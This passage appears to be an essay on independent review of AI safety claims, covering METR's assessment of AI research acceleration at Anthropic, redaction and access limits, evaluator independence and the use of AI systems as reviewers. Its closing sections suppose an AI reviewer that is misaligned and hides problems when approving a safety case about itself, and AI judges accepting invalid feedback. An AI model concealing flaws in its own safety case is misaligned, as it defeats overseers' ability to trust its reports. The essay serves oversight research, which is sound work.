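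METR had also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Brinsa notes that METR's staff did not all agree on the conclusion.

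Those figures are too uncertain to settle whether the rate of progress has doubled. Under the safety policy that Anthropic adopted in July, one threshold is met when the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Early in November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The timing suggests that the review mattered, although the company was already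 moving toward that conclusion.

### What reviewers may see and publish

A review is limited by the evidence reviewers can see and by what they can publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, so the reviewers could not check the report against the data behind it. Anthropic could redact or veto the review but did neither. After hearing Anthropic's comments, the reviewers changed only minor wording, clarifications and some of their methodology.

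METR had far better access for its work on research speed, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. It could also tell readers whether redactions affected its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster, which is a serious concern given worries about an AI race. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Readers still have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it (quoted by Brinsa).

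This trade-off can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning. METR found that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are currently too vague to verify, so investigators should spend their time producing evidence instead of certifying those claims. Publishing it would let other companies try the same safety measures and let outside scientists disagree. It would also let people evaluate the evaluators, making it harder for a company to choose friendly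 ones. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. In its report on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, METR described its methods but did not share its prompts or code.

Financial independence is the easiest kind to check. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. It has given a METR team "employee-like access" and works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. METR runs on donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy. It took no payment for the eleven-week assessment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models.

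An unpaid evaluator can still depend on a developer for access. Anthropic could decline METR's requests for information, and METR's work would suffer if the invitations stopped. This gives an evaluator a reason to soften its conclusions, but there is little sign that METR did so. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence publicly in May, and Anthropic gave it more access in August. One good relationship does not protect the next evaluator, or the same one after a more damaging finding, so the right to investigate and publish should not depend on the developer's goodwill.

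### Agreement among experts

Experts who agree may have made the same mistake, and this is more likely when they learned from each other. The field is small. Barnes, who worked on debate with Christiano, founded METR, which began as part of the Alignment Research Center, and Cotra helped write *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They may well be the best available reviewers, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers with different training. The team that reviewed DeepMind's case included specialists in older safety-critical industries, and in one counter-case they raised an objection that AI researchers might not have thought of. In aviation and medicine, regulators don't rely on product testing alone but also examine how the organisation works.

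A review can also be correct but arrive after the developer has replaced the model. METR published its finding about Anthropic's mid-July models 113 days later. If progress had doubled in speed, the company would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about seven and a half months.

### AI systems as reviewers

AI reviewers could keep up more easily than human reviewers, and may be the only ones able to follow a superhuman system's argument. Anthropic has already tried a version of this in its August report, which includes Claude's review of the misalignment risk assessment.

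AI reviewers are most useful when somebody can check their objections. For example, anyone could confirm the bug that Claude found in the Rust compiler by compiling a short program. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' study helped only in the pairings where the judge checked their claims. Many objections to a safety case are harder to confirm. No program can show whether a comparison between AI systems and human employees is too loose, so people have to decide. A fluent but mistaken objection can waste their time or mislead them.

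AI approval deserves less trust than AI criticism. If Claude points out a gap in an argument that Claude is safe, people can check the gap without trusting Claude. If Claude reports no problems, the argument may be sound, or Claude may be misaligned and hiding something. Jain and colleagues' experiment gives a more ordinary reason for caution, since their AI judges had no motive to deceive and still accepted most of the invalid feedback.

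Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes, and Kohli's nine judges often made the same ones. Shared mistakes can also make the estimate of how many flaws remain too low. If two copies of a model each find the same ten flaws, the calculation gives a total of ten and implies that none remain, even if both copies missed a fatal one. Using reviewers from different developers, with different information, would make the estimate more believable. Planting flaws in an argument, as red teams do in auditing games, would measure how many the reviewers miss, at least for the kinds of flaw that people can invent.

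Another danger is that AI systems will write the safety case, other AI systems will approve it, and the people responsible will sign something they do not understand. Barrett and colleagues warn that AI-written documents can look coherent even when nobody understood the system. They propose that decision-makers record what they do and do not understand, and be ready to explain the argument, reason from it, predict what the system will do, challenge the case and revise it. The team designed tests of these abilities for its two trial scenarios but has not yet tried them on anyone.

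For a superhuman system, the decision-maker may fail such a test no matter how good the argument is. Barrett and colleagues suggest that knowing about this failure would be useful. A person who cannot explain why a system is safe, even with help from AI reviewers, can still decide not to deploy it.
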